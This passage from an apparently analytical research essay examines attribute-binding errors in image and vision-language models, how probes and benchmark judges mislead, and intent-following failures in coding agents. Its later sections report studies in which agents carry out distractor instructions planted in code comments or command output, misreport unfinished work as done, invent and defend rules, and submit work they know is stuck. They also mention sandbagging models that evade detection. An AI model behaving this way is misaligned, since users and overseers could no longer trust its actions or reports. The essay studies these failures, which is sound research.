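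*ORCA* (2026) treats this as a training problem. It argues that text encoders preserve a prompt's structure in a form suited to language, and that the usual training does not directly reward generators for matching their images to that structure. Adding a training signal from a visual encoder improved GenEval scores, with some of the largest gains on attribute binding. The models tested were small research models, and one of the best scores was 0.291 out of 1, so it is unclear how much the method would help a leading generator.

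### How models carry a pairing to the answer

When binding works, researchers can sometimes trace how. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Feng and Steinhardt found that language models reading statements such as "the coffee is in Box Z and the stone is in Box M" attach a matching tag, called a binding ID, to each box and its contents. To answer a question about Box Z, a model retrieves the contents with the same tag.

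They tested this by changing the internal states. When they swapped the coffee's state with the stone's, the model still gave the right answers, because each state's tag moved with it. When they replaced the coffee's state with that of another item with the same tag, the model put the new item in Box Z. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) later found that these tags depend heavily on the order in which a text mentions things.

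*Visual symbolic mechanisms* found that vision-language models use an object's position in a similar way. The models saw a picture and a sentence that named all the objects but one, and had to name the last. They did this in three stages:

1. For each object in the sentence, the model retrieves an index of its position in the picture.
2. It selects the index of the object that the sentence has not named.
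3. It uses that index to look up the object's colour and shape.

In pictures of two coloured animals, the researchers replaced one animal's index with the other's. All seven models then usually named the wrong animal's colour, and the intervention worked more than 79% of the time at each of the three stages.

The indices also help explain binding errors. They were less distinct when objects shared colours and shapes, which is when models make more mistakes. The researchers recorded indices from scenes with distinct objects and inserted them while the models processed scenes with shared features.

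| Model | Distinct features | Shared features | Shared features, clean index inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 70.3% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| LLaVA 1.5 13B | 75.0% | 41.2% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 91.2% | 69.0% | 80.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 89.9% | 51.2% | 62.3% |

The inserted index specified a place in the picture, not a colour or shape. Where it corrected an answer, the model must already have stored the right features at that place and originally failed to read them out. However, inserting clean indices recovered only a tenth to a half of the accuracy the models lost when objects shared features. The rest of the loss may have other causes, or the inserted indices may have been imperfect. The paper suggests training models to point at objects as one way to strengthen the indices.

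### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe may work out a pairing that the model never did. The pixels of a picture already contain the full bit about which shape is red, and a powerful enough program could extract it from them. Finding that bit inside a model therefore shows little about the model unless the probe is simple. But a simple probe can miss information. In DINOv2's summary token, the linear probe found less than a third of what the neural network probe found.

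Control tasks help show how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself rather than the model. In one kind, researchers shuffle the labels and train the same probe again. If it does as well on meaningless labels, its original score is weak evidence about the model. Another kind applies the probe to a network that should lack the ability. Koishigarina and colleagues trained versions of CLIP's encoders only to register which attributes were present. Linear probes still named the right colour 66% of the time from pictures and 85% from captions. Probes on captions encoded by the original CLIP did better, at 100%, but that score should be compared with the 85%, not with the 12% expected from guessing among eight colours.

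Even a simple probe that passes its controls may find directions that the model hardly uses, as Savietto and colleagues' colour probes did. A stronger test is to change the representation and check whether the output changes as predicted, as in the experiments with tags and indices.

Interventions can also mislead. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object was relative to another. For questions about above and below, a probe could read an answer from the model's states with 94% accuracy, but the model was right only 59% of the time. Strengthening the direction linked to that answer raised the model's accuracy to 79%, which looked like evidence of a hidden ability.

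Liao and colleagues then replaced every picture with a grey rectangle. The model still answered 60% of these questions correctly, and the intervention added 19 points, compared with 21 for the real pictures. The model tended to answer "above" regardless of the picture, and the intervention had mostly strengthened that tendency. On left/right questions, accuracy fell from 82% to 49% without the picture, so the model had been using the picture for those.

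For front and back, the model was right 31% of the time with the picture and 45% without it, so it was using the picture but getting the direction backwards. The same reversal appeared in seven of eight models from five families. That makes a shared flaw in how the models learned to read depth more likely than sabotage, which someone who saw only the answers might suspect.

### What verdict a readout failure deserves

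The Codex definition of misalignment includes latent abilities, but a probe alone doesn't show that a model has one, because the model itself has to be able to give the answer. The evidence is stronger when a small change brings out the pairing in the model's own output without supplying it. CLIP with the added matrix comes close to this. Its caption embeddings also distinguish a request for a red cube from one for a blue cube, so CLIP arguably meets both of the definition's conditions and counts as misaligned.

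CLIP is better described as having a latent ability that it cannot use as it stands than as misaligned, since its image and text encoders store the same fact in different forms. Koishigarina and colleagues suspect that training did not reward matching these forms, because recognising which things are present is usually enough to find the right caption. If misalignment included every case where the training objective leaves out something users want, it would cover every skill that training neglected. The term would then no longer distinguish a model that pursues the wrong goal from one that never learned to connect two of its parts.

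The verdict should change if something else displaces the pairing. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) looked at pictures in which the correct count differs from the one general knowledge would suggest. When a Qwen model gave the familiar number, probes found strong evidence of the correct one at a middle layer in 49.8% of cases for the smaller model and 62.5% for the larger. Later layers then favoured the familiar number. If a plain instruction to trust the picture corrected these answers, the model could have used the correct count all along, and "intent-following failure" would be a reasonable name. If only a change to the model's internals worked, "readout failure" would fit better.

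A readout failure can also be a capability limit in a later part of the model. In the study on counting coloured blocks, researchers trained only Qwen's language component, on 800 examples, and the model's score rose from 3.0% to 68.6%. The vision component had supplied the information from the start, but the language component may have had to learn how to count with it. The skill it learned was also narrow. When asked which colours were most common, the trained model answered correctly 35.0% of the time from the pictures and 74.2% of the time when the researchers gave it its own counts as text.

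## What benchmark scores and easier versions of a task reveal

Evaluators need a model's weights to probe its internals. They don't have the weights for most leading image generators, so they have to work from outputs. They can measure how often the model fails, and whether it still fails when they make the task easier without changing what they ask for. Both measurements need a judge to score the outputs, so some of the recorded failures may be the judge's mistakes.

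### Failures that belong to the judge

In December 2025, Kamath and colleagues published an audit of GenEval's automatic verdicts, based on 23,226 human judgements of pictures from eight generators. Three people looked at each picture and said whether it matched the prompt and whether it was well drawn. Only the first answer counted, and the second question was there to keep people from marking down a correct picture for being ugly.

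Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 75.4% on GenEval but 93.1% when people judged its pictures. GenEval therefore failed about 24.6% of the pictures, while people failed 6.9%. Even if GenEval failed every picture that people rejected, people accepted at least 17.7 of those 24.6 points, or 72% of the pictures GenEval failed. A researcher looking for the cause of this model's GenEval failures would mostly be studying errors by GenEval's detector. These errors also changed the ranking. Another model, Bagel, scored higher than Gemini on GenEval (78.8% to 75.4%) but lower when people judged the pictures (87.7% to 93.1%).

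Newer judges can be poor too. *SANEval* compared automatic scores with four people's ratings of 500 pictures. GenEval's scores had a correlation of −0.03 with the ratings, which is essentially zero. SANEval's own judge reached 0.22, or 0.10 when the researchers stopped rounding the average human rating. The four people agreed closely with each other, so careless rating doesn't explain the low correlations. Experts also checked 24,012 objects that SANEval's judge had marked in pictures and found 96.6% of them correct. They didn't check for objects the judge had missed, which may partly explain why its scores matched the human ratings so poorly.

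Breaking a question into smaller ones helps a judge answer it. On 117 hard questions, the judge that Hu and colleagues used agreed with people 68.4% of the time when it answered directly, and 91.5% when it first marked the relevant objects. Across all 365 questions checked against human answers, it wrongly failed 13 pictures and wrongly passed 4, so its remaining errors tend to make the generator look worse than it is.

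### What independent errors predict

GenEval 2 counts each object, attribute, number and relation in a prompt as one requirement. "Three pink pigs" has three requirements, and "three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five. A picture passes only if it meets all of them. In the human study, Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts scored best on both measures, meeting 85.3% of the individual requirements but all of the requirements for only 35.8% of the prompts.

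This looks like a model that can draw the parts and can't put them together. But all-or-nothing scoring produces a large gap even if the model has no trouble combining anything. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the formula for a task with N steps, each of which fails independently with probability ε:

P(all correct) = (1 − ε)^N

For Qwen-Image, 1 − ε is 0.853. The formula predicts success on 62% of prompts with three requirements and 20% of prompts with ten. GenEval 2 has the same number of prompts at each length from three to ten, so the predicted overall score is the plain average:

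(0.853³ + 0.853⁴ + … + 0.853¹⁰) / 8 ≈ 0.38

The actual score of 35.8% is only about two points lower. People scored 400 of the model's pictures, and a two-point gap in a sample that size could easily be chance. A low prompt score alone is therefore not evidence of binding failure.

The same decline appears in tasks without colours or shapes. *SWE-IF* (2025) tested models on writing code while following several instructions at once. Even the best models followed a single instruction less than 90% of the time, and when given three or more, most of the leading models followed all of them less than half the time.

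The breakdown by prompt length is more informative than the total. Kamath and colleagues report it for prompts in their original wording, on which Qwen-Image met 82.0% of requirements and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image met 84.4%. The table compares the share of prompts that people judged entirely right with the share expected if each requirement were met independently at those rates.

| Requirements | Qwen-Image, predicted | Qwen-Image, actual | Gemini, predicted | Gemini, actual |
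|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 58% | 60% | 58% |
| 4 | 45% | 46% | 51% | 58% |
| 5 | 37% | 40% | 43% | 42% |
| 6 | 30% | 34% | 36% | 36% |
| 7 | 25% | 10% | 31% | 18% |
| 8 | 20% | 20% | 26% | 20% |
| 9 | 17% | 4% | 22% | 12% |
| 10 | 14% | 2% | 18% | 4% |

Both models do about as well as predicted with up to six requirements, and mostly worse with seven or more. Each actual figure comes from only 50 pictures, so a single row is weak evidence, but the last four rows together cover 200 pictures per model. Over those rows, both models fell short of the predictions by too much to be chance. Qwen-Image succeeded 9% of the time against a predicted 19%, and Gemini 13.5% against 24%.

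Part of the shortfall comes from using one average rate for requirements of unequal difficulty. Qwen-Image drew 99.1% of objects correctly and 85.6% of attributes, but only 70.3% of counts and 60.2% of positions. One of the prompts with ten requirements asks for "two stone motorcycles behind six green rabbits behind a black violin", which has three objects, three attributes, two counts and two positions. Multiplying the separate rates gives

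0.991³ × 0.856³ × 0.703² × 0.602² ≈ 0.11

or 11%, compared with 14% from the average rate. This moves the prediction towards the actual 2% but leaves most of the gap. Text tasks vary in the same way. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o always succeeded when asked to include a title, but hit a specific character count only 62% of the time.

### Why swapped colours can hide in the score

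Errors are also not independent, and the dependence can raise the score as well as lower it. *Sanzaru* (2026) tests teams of models on a wire-cutting task. Teams succeeded 79% of the time when they had to make one cut. If errors were independent, they would have succeeded 31% of the time with five cuts. They succeeded 52% of the time, because a team that gets through its first cut can use the same procedure for the rest.

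Failures also cluster in image generation. If a model leaves out a flamingo, it also misses the requirements for the flamingo's colour, number and position, so one picture has four failures. For the same total number of failures, this clustering leaves more pictures with none. That may be why FLUX.1-dev, which met only 67.0% of requirements, got 15.3% of prompts entirely right, when independent errors would predict 11%.

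Swapping colours also produces errors that occur together. Suppose a generator always draws a cube and a sphere but swaps their colours in 20% of pictures. Each colour is then right 80% of the time, so if the errors were independent, both would be right 64% of the time. Instead, both are right 80% of the time, because each swap makes both colours wrong. The generator therefore scores well above the independence baseline even though its only fault is in binding colours to objects.

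So a score that matches the baseline doesn't rule out binding errors. Interference that gets worse as objects are added would pull scores on long prompts below the baseline, while swaps within a picture push the score above it. These effects can cancel out in the total, so someone has to look at the pictures. Kamath and colleagues did, and found that many of the attribute errors occurred because the model mixed up the different attributes that the prompt gave to different objects. That is better evidence of binding failure than the 35.8%, though they don't say how many errors were of this kind. An evaluator could measure the effect of a second colour by comparing how often the cube comes out red in "a red cube and a sphere" and in "a red cube and a blue sphere", since only the second prompt includes another colour that the model could confuse with red.

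The models in the audit are no longer the best. In *Qwen-Image-Bench*'s human ratings from May 2026, Qwen-Image scored 3.04 out of 10 for fit to the prompt, about a third of GPT Image 2's score. But even a better model that met 98% of requirements would still fail 18% of prompts with ten requirements, if its errors were independent.

### Splitting the scene

If a model fails because it has to keep too many objects apart, it should do better when it gets the same objects in smaller groups. Campbell and colleagues, whose search, counting and description tasks gave the evidence of interference, tested this with 200 puzzles. Each puzzle had a source pair of objects and two target pairs. The objects in the source pair might have the same shape but different colours, and the model had to choose the target pair with the same two relations. The other target pair matched on only one relation. In one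 condition, all six objects appeared in a single image. In the other, the model received each pair as a separate image, one after another.

The models also answered simpler questions about the same puzzles, such as how two objects were related and what all the colours and shapes were. Each cell below gives accuracy with one image, then with three.

| Model | Analogy | Relations within pairs | All colours and shapes |
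|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 91% → 99% | 80% → 91% | 85% → 100% |
| GPT-4o | 99% → 100% | 88% → 98% | 97% → 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 100% → 100% | 92% → 99% | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini Ultra 1.5 | 56% → 60% | 84% → 89% | 100% → 100% |

GPT-4V made almost no errors on the analogies, or in naming colours and shapes, when the scene was shown in three parts. It could evidently do the reasoning, and most of its errors came from difficulty reading a crowded picture.

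Gemini, by contrast, named every colour and shape correctly even with one image, yet it scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing on the analogies. Splitting the scene raised its score by four points, which could be chance with 200 puzzles. Its errors must therefore come later, when it compares the relations. Campbell and colleagues conclude that weak performance on visual analogies may come from difficulty with scenes of many objects, which fits GPT-4V well but not Gemini.

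The simpler questions are an imperfect guide to what a model needs for the harder one. Claude solved every analogy from a single image but described only 92% of the relations correctly, even though solving the analogies seems to depend on those relations. Testing only the relations would have underestimated Claude's ability to solve the analogies.

A gain from splitting is evidence about the conditions under which a model can do a task, just as a longer look helps people who make illusory conjunctions. It is no reason to think the model was holding back with one image. It also doesn't prove that interference was the cause, because three images may get more processing than one, and each object may take up more of its image. A useful control would be to show the model three copies of the full scene. If that helped as much as splitting, the number of objects per image would not explain the gain.

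For an image generator, the equivalent easier version is to request a red cube and then ask the model to add a blue sphere. This is easier, but each step mentions only one colour and one shape, so the generator never has to work out which colour goes with which shape. Success shows that the generator can draw both objects and leave the cube alone while adding the sphere, but it might still swap the colours when asked for both at once.

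### Rewriting the prompt

Many image systems have a language model expand the user's prompt before the generator draws anything. In the GenEval audit, this expansion raised FLUX.1-dev's human-judged score from 73.1% to 95.3%. Its failures fell by more than four-fifths with no change to its weights, so it must have been able to draw most of the scenes it had got wrong. Stable Diffusion 3.5 rose from 77.0% to 92.8%. Qwen-Image had less room to improve and rose from 92.4% to 94.8%.

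It is less clear why FLUX.1-dev failed to draw those scenes the first time, because rewriting a prompt changes several things at once. In one example that Kamath and colleagues gave their rewriter, "a green bus and a purple microwave" becomes a paragraph that describes the bus and the microwave in separate sentences, which makes it clearer which colour belongs to which object. The paragraph also puts the bus on the left and the microwave on the right, which the original prompt leaves open. Its length may matter too, because FLUX.1-dev's developers trained it with expanded prompts, so a request of a few words could be unfamiliar input.

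An evaluator can test these explanations by adding one element at a time. A version that keeps the original phrase and adds only a description of the floor and lighting would test the effect of length. A version that gives each object its own sentence, without describing the layout, would test whether the generator had trouble extracting the pairing from the short phrase.

The total also doesn't show which failures went away. GenEval has 553 prompts in six categories, and only one category asks for two objects in different colours. The rest cover single objects, pairs of objects, single colours, counts and positions. The 22-point gain could therefore come from fixing many binding errors or only a few.

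In GenEval 2, rewriting the prompts raised the share of requirements that FLUX.1-dev met from 67.0% to 80.4%, and the share of prompts it got entirely right from 15.3% to 29.5%. If errors on each requirement were independent, a model that met 80.4% of requirements would get about 27% of prompts entirely right. The higher share of fully correct prompts is therefore roughly what we would expect if the model had become better at meeting individual requirements but not particularly better at combining them.

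### When the rewriter does the work

Rewriting a prompt can also give the generator the answer to a problem it couldn't solve. Hu and colleagues found this with GenOlympiad, their October 2026 benchmark. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, the share of prompts that passed every check rose from 14.9% to 33.0%. GenOlympiad scores are low by design, because the benchmark includes only prompts that gave five leading generators trouble, so a low score is little evidence of how a generator handles ordinary requests.

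Much of that gain came from the prompts with an unstated calculation, where success rose to 55.8%. For example, a prompt for 23 dice that add up to 131 requires finding a suitable combination, such as sixteen sixes and seven fives. Once the rewriter has written that down, the generator only has to draw it. The gain shows that GPT-Image-2.5 can often carry out such a plan, but not that it can make one. The ability to do the sum belongs to the combined system, and an evaluator who credited it to the image model would overestimate how well that model performs without the rewriter.

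Other results from the same benchmark support this reading. PromptEnhancer-32B, a smaller rewriter, left the overall score almost unchanged at 15.1%. It might have helped more if GPT-Image-2.5 could already do the calculations and needed only a clearer request. GPT-5.6 Sol, the rewriter in the combined system, passed 53.3% of the calculation prompts when it drew the pictures by writing web-page code instead of using the image model, close to the combined system's 55.8%.

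The drop from 18.4% to 12.5% on prompts about perspective and three-dimensional layout may not be real. When Hu and colleagues ran GPT-Image-2.5 a second time without rewriting, it scored 16.5%. GenOlympiad has about 90 prompts per category on average, so a six-point difference is only about five pictures.

GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28.2% of these prompts when it drew them in code, so it could work out some of what they required, but its rewritten prompts didn't help GPT-Image-2.5. Words may be a poor way to describe exact perspective, or the image model may be unable to use the description. Either way, wording alone is unlikely to have been the problem. If an image generator still fails after a capable model has worked out the answer and rewritten the prompt, that is better evidence of a capability limit than a failure on the original prompt.

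### Trying again

Repeated sampling leaves the request exactly as it was. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A generator that gets a prompt right 2% of the time has a 48% chance of producing at least one correct picture in 32 tries. With enough tries, a generator with almost any success rate above zero is nearly certain to produce one.

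*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that a language model's chance of failing every try at a single problem shrinks exponentially with the number of tries, but that the average over a whole benchmark improves more slowly because some problems have a tiny chance of success. Suppose the 2% is an average, and the generator succeeds 4% of the time on half the prompts and never on the other half. In 32 tries per prompt, it would then produce a correct picture for only 36% of the prompts. More tries would help only with the first half, so an evaluator needs the results for each prompt separately.

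More tries also make a lucky success more likely. A generator that paired colours and shapes at random would almost certainly get the red cube and blue sphere right at least once in 32 tries. With four objects in four colours, it would still have a 74% chance of getting every pairing right at least once, so the chance baseline has to rise with the number of tries.

When a model draws several pictures for a prompt, someone still has to find the correct one. In *EPIC*, Mun, Cho and Ok (2026) had the generator FLUX.2-Klein-9B draw 32 pictures for each GenEval 2 prompt and used another model to pick the best. The overall score rose from 34.2 to 41.6, but the score for prompts with ten requirements fell from 17.2 to 16.5.

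These are GenEval 2's automatic scores, which are more lenient than the human verdicts. The judge gives a probability that the picture meets each requirement, and the score is the geometric mean of those probabilities. If a picture clearly meets nine of ten requirements and has a 0.1 probability of meeting the last, it scores 0.1^(1/10), or about 0.79, though a person would probably fail it. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scores 44.6 by this method and 31.0 with human judges. The automatic scores are useful for comparing methods, but they aren't the share of correct pictures.

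The result at ten requirements may have stayed flat because the generator never drew a much better picture, or because it did and the model choosing among the 32 missed it. A second experiment makes a firm limit in the generator less likely. Mun and colleagues had the same generator draw from several rewordings of each prompt, and checked every requirement separately until a picture passed or they reached 32 tries. Without editing any pictures, they got a score of 64.0 overall and 37.5 on prompts with ten requirements. The rewording and the more careful checks were both new, so we can't say how much each contributed. But FLUX.2-Klein-9B drew all of those pictures, so the best-of-32 result had badly underestimated what it could do.

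With editing added, the full system scored 71.5. Most of that improvement has little to do with binding, since the score for counts rose from 57.6 to 85.0 while the score for attributes rose only from 88.9 to 92.2. The system may also have benefited from GenEval 2's simple prompts, which it broke down into a complete list of requirements 97.6% of the time. On DrawBench, whose prompts are more varied, it did so 73.5% of the time. People who compared its DrawBench pictures with those from four other methods, including a single try, saw no significant difference in how well they matched the prompt.

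A generator that still fails after careful prompt rewriting and many well-checked tries probably has a capability limit. It could also be withholding an ability, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that evaluators could not reliably tell such models from ordinary ones.

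## Intent-following failures in models that can do the task

Showing that a model could have done better is easier in programming than in drawing. A program can check whether a file exists or a test passes, and an evaluator can give the same model the same task with a fuller instruction. Requests to coding agents (language models that run commands and edit files) are also compositional. They combine a goal with details of how to reach it and limits on what else the agent may do, so an agent can reach the goal and still not do what the user asked.

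### Carrying out instructions the user never gave

Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, tested whether agents use the information a task requires and ignore instructions that have nothing to do with it. They adapted 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of programming and system administration, in three steps:

1. They cut details from each instruction until Claude Opus 4.7 could no longer do the task from the instruction alone. Six tasks stayed solvable however much they cut, so they dropped those.
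2. They put the missing details, called the cue, somewhere agents look while working, such as a comment in the code or the output of a common command.
3. Beside the cue they put a distractor, an instruction to do something harmless that the task does not need.

In one task, the user wants the agent to recover missing rows from a database. The cue is a statement that the database's log file is corrupted and that there should be 11 records. The distractor is an instruction to save the operating system's kernel version to a file.

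Each cue and distractor contained a unique marker, so the researchers could search the agent's terminal output to find which ones it had seen. Carrying out a distractor left a trace, such as a new file. The researchers used the original Terminal-Bench test to check whether the agent had done the task.

Cue utilisation, U, is the share of tasks an agent solved after seeing the cue, counting only tasks that the same agent had solved with the full instruction. Distraction resistance, R, is the share of the distractors it saw that it did not carry out. The task alignment score T is the two multiplied together, which for GPT-5.5 gives 0.85 × 0.27 = 0.23. These are the scores of five of the ten agents:

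| Agent | Terminal-Bench tasks solved | U | R | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 85% | 27% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70% | 77% | 94% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 75% | 12% | 9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 51% | 66% | 50% | 33% |
| Qwen-3.6-35B | 31% | 72% | 52% | 37% |

The ten agents carried out the distractor in 1,331 of the 2,250 trials where it appeared (59%). Most of these agents used the cue, did the user's task and also did the extra job, which Mavali and colleagues call over-compliance.

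Being better at the tasks did little to prevent this. The correlation between the share of Terminal-Bench tasks solved and T is 0.34, but it falls to −0.30 without Opus 4.7. With so few agents, neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

The agents' ability is hardly in doubt, because leaving a file unwritten takes no skill. It is less clear whether they could tell what the user wanted, which the Codex definition of misalignment also requires. In the database task, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would ignore the distractor because it was "not from the user", while GPT-5.5 wrote that the job "also requires" saving the kernel version. If GPT-5.5's note reflects how it arrived at its actions, it was trying to satisfy the user but had lost track of who asked for what. This would somewhat resemble a binding error, with an instruction attached to the wrong person instead of a colour to the wrong shape.

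Mavali and colleagues tested a defence called RUP, which adds reminders of the instructions to what the agent reads. In a single run, it raised the distraction resistance of GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model, from 24% to 80% and left its cue utilisation at about 63%. The reminders don't identify the distractor, so GPT-5.4 mini must already have been able to pick it out. The result did not carry over fully to MiniMax M2.7 and Qwen-3.6-35B, which resisted more distractors with RUP but also made less use of the cues. RUP may simply have made them less likely to act on anything they read.

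A high resistance score can also come from a capability limit. Agents carried out only 11% of the distractors hidden in images, video and other binary files, compared with 53% to 73% of those placed elsewhere. Mavali and colleagues suspect that the agents could not reliably read the binary files.

### Requests that leave out part of what the user wants

Following only the user's own words would not be safe either, because users leave things out. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop owner whose checkout keeps timing out and who asks for a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through, so an agent that does exactly what the owner asked will charge customers twice.

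The TiGanEval benchmark has 64 software and research tasks with five requirements each. The opening instruction covers at most two of the five, and the agent can work out the rest from the project's code and records or by running experiments. When a submission fails, a language model playing the user describes one visible consequence, such as a double charge, and the agent can try again, up to four submissions in all. As a control, the same agents also received instructions that stated all five requirements.

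With the full instruction, eight leading models met every requirement on 61% to 83% of tasks at the first submission. With the partial one they lost 53 to 67 points, and GPT-5.6-Sol fell from 64% to 11%. Liu and colleagues then audited 100 failed episodes from all twelve models they tested and gave each a main cause:

| What went wrong | Episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one it had made up, and defended it | 25 |
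| The agent's own test run printed the violation, but the agent changed nothing | 21 |
| It fixed the case the user reported but not the rule behind it | 11 |
| It built in the user's mistaken belief although the records contradicted it | 10 |
| It never ran the test that would have settled the matter | 5 |
| A repair broke something that had worked | 4 |
| It collapsed, for example by repeating one call or running out of room to read | 24 |

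Of the 18 audited episodes from the four small Qwen and Gemma models, 14 ended in collapse, compared with 12% of the leading models' episodes. Given the full instruction, the best of the small models completed only 16% of the tasks, and none of the others completed more than 2%. These models could not do the work under any wording, so there is no point in asking whether they followed the user's intent.

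Liu and colleagues describe the 72 episodes in the first five rows as failures to use evidence rather than failures of execution. That seems right, but most of them are not clearly intent-following failures. The full instruction supplies the missing rule, so an agent that succeeds with it can implement the rule but may not be able to infer it. The 21 episodes in which the agent's own test printed the violation are the closest to intent-following failures, because the agent had the evidence. Even in those episodes, the agent may have failed to connect the printed line with what the user wanted.

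An agent's written reasoning can help distinguish these failures from capability limits. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks from which annotators have removed facts that only a person could supply, and gives the agents a tool for asking. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database-query tasks within three attempts when it had all the facts and 39% when it had to ask for them. In 45% of the failures that the researchers classed as alignment failures, it wrote that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. The GPT models usually did not notice that anything was missing, and their questions resolved only 14% and 23% of the gaps. All these models scored low when they had to ask, but only Opus 4.6's reasoning shows that it recognised the problem and carried on.

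### Consistent errors and scattered errors

Most models leave no such record, so it would be useful to learn something from the errors alone. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, propose to look at how consistent they are. They ask a model the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split its average error in two:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance is how much its answers differ from each other. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and approaches 1 as its mistakes become inconsistent.

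Suppose a picture shows a red cube and a blue sphere, and two models each name the cube's colour ten times, choosing from four colours. Both are right four times. Each answer is recorded as 1 for the chosen colour and 0 for the others, and its error is the sum of the squared differences from the correct values. A wrong answer has an error of 2, because the values for red and the chosen colour are each off by 1. With six wrong answers in ten, each model's average error is 1.2.

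| | Red | Blue | Green | Yellow | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Model B | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Model A's average answer is 0.4 red and 0.6 blue, so its squared bias is (1 − 0.4)² + 0.6² = 0.72. For model B it is 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48. The rest of each model's total error of 1.2 is variance. Hägele and colleagues mainly use a version based on the logarithms of probabilities, but they also ran this one and got similar results.

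Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all current in summer 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. The extra time that harder questions take did not fully explain this, because longer answers to the same question were also more incoherent than shorter ones, and about as accurate.

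Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but, if anything, less consistent errors on the hardest ones. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the networks learned the right target before they learned to reach it reliably.

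Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That conclusion depends on treating bias as the sign of a wrong goal, and they write that failures dominated by bias correspond to "consistent pursuit of the wrong objective".

### Why consistency is a poor guide to aims

In the example, model A is the more consistent of the two, and its errors are binding errors, in which it gives the sphere's colour for the cube. Losing track of which colour belongs to which object is enough to explain these errors, without any aim. Real models also make systematic errors without an evident aim, as the vision-language models that reversed front and back did.

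The paper further divides bias into two gaps, one between the model's average behaviour and its training objective, and one between that objective and what the developers intended. Inability counts toward the first gap whenever it produces the same wrong answer each time. Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objectives for their tasks were not meaningfully wrong. If so, the bias they measured came mostly from models falling short of a sound objective, and some of that shortfall could be inability.

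Scattered errors are no better as a sign of a limit. Model B gives the right answer more often than any other answer, so a majority vote over many tries would almost always be correct, while the same vote would make model A wrong nearly every time. Scattered errors can therefore be evidence of an ability that a single answer doesn't reliably show. A model that failed on purpose could also pick its wrong answers at random, which would make its errors look incoherent.

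Error-incoherence also depends on settings. If a developer fixes the prompt and makes a model always give its most likely answer, the variance disappears and any remaining error counts as bias, although the model's abilities and aims have not changed. The measure is useful for predicting whether a second try will help. To learn about the model's aims, an evaluator has to change the scene or the request and see what pattern the consistent errors follow.

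### What sets these failures apart from binding errors

Binding errors caused by interference become more common as objects share more features. There is no reason to expect this pattern from a model that can keep the parts of a request separate but is following some other rule. Its errors should depend on whether the request conflicts with that rule, even when the request is short and simple.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 real coding sessions with a language model and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what an agent had done. In 38% of these, the agent had broken an explicit constraint, for example by turning a small change to one database column into a full migration. If agents broke constraints because the work overloaded them, they should also have written more faulty code in the same sessions. But the two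 problems occurred together at only 0.71 times the rate expected by chance. This is some evidence against overload, but it is indirect, because the study counts only problems that developers complained about, and someone whose program has just crashed may not bother to mention a broken rule.

Whether errors grow with similarity doesn't always distinguish a capability limit from a failure to follow intent. MiniMax M2.7 resisted 88% of distractors unrelated to the task, 68% of those that matched the surrounding project and 50% of those written to fit the task itself. This pattern could reflect interference, but a distractor that fits the task is also more plausible as something the user would want. To separate these explanations, an evaluator could keep the distractor's wording fixed and vary only how clearly it comes from someone other than the user. A binding problem can also occur without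 errors that grow with overlap, as when an image generator swaps colours between objects equally often in every scene.

Another sign of an intent-following failure is that the behaviour follows a rule that training could have rewarded. In 23% of Tang and colleagues' episodes, the agent misreported its work, typically by saying that something was finished or working when it was not. They suggest that rewards may favour responses that look complete, while honest reporting is harder to measure. Over-compliance also fits this pattern, because training a model to follow instructions could easily teach it to follow any instruction it reads.

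But a reward can also leave a model with a real limit, as happened with CLIP, whose training seldom required the skill it lacks. An evaluator can also easily think of a reward after the fact, since Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem guarantees that some reward fits any behaviour. The rule counts as evidence only if the evaluator states it beforehand and it predicts new cases. For instance, an agent rewarded for looking finished should overstate its progress more when nobody can check. Some failures also fit no obvious reward. In 25 of the audited TiGanEval episodes, agents made up rules and defended them. Training may have favoured sounding sure of those rules, but it is hard to see why it would have favoured the particular rules they made up.

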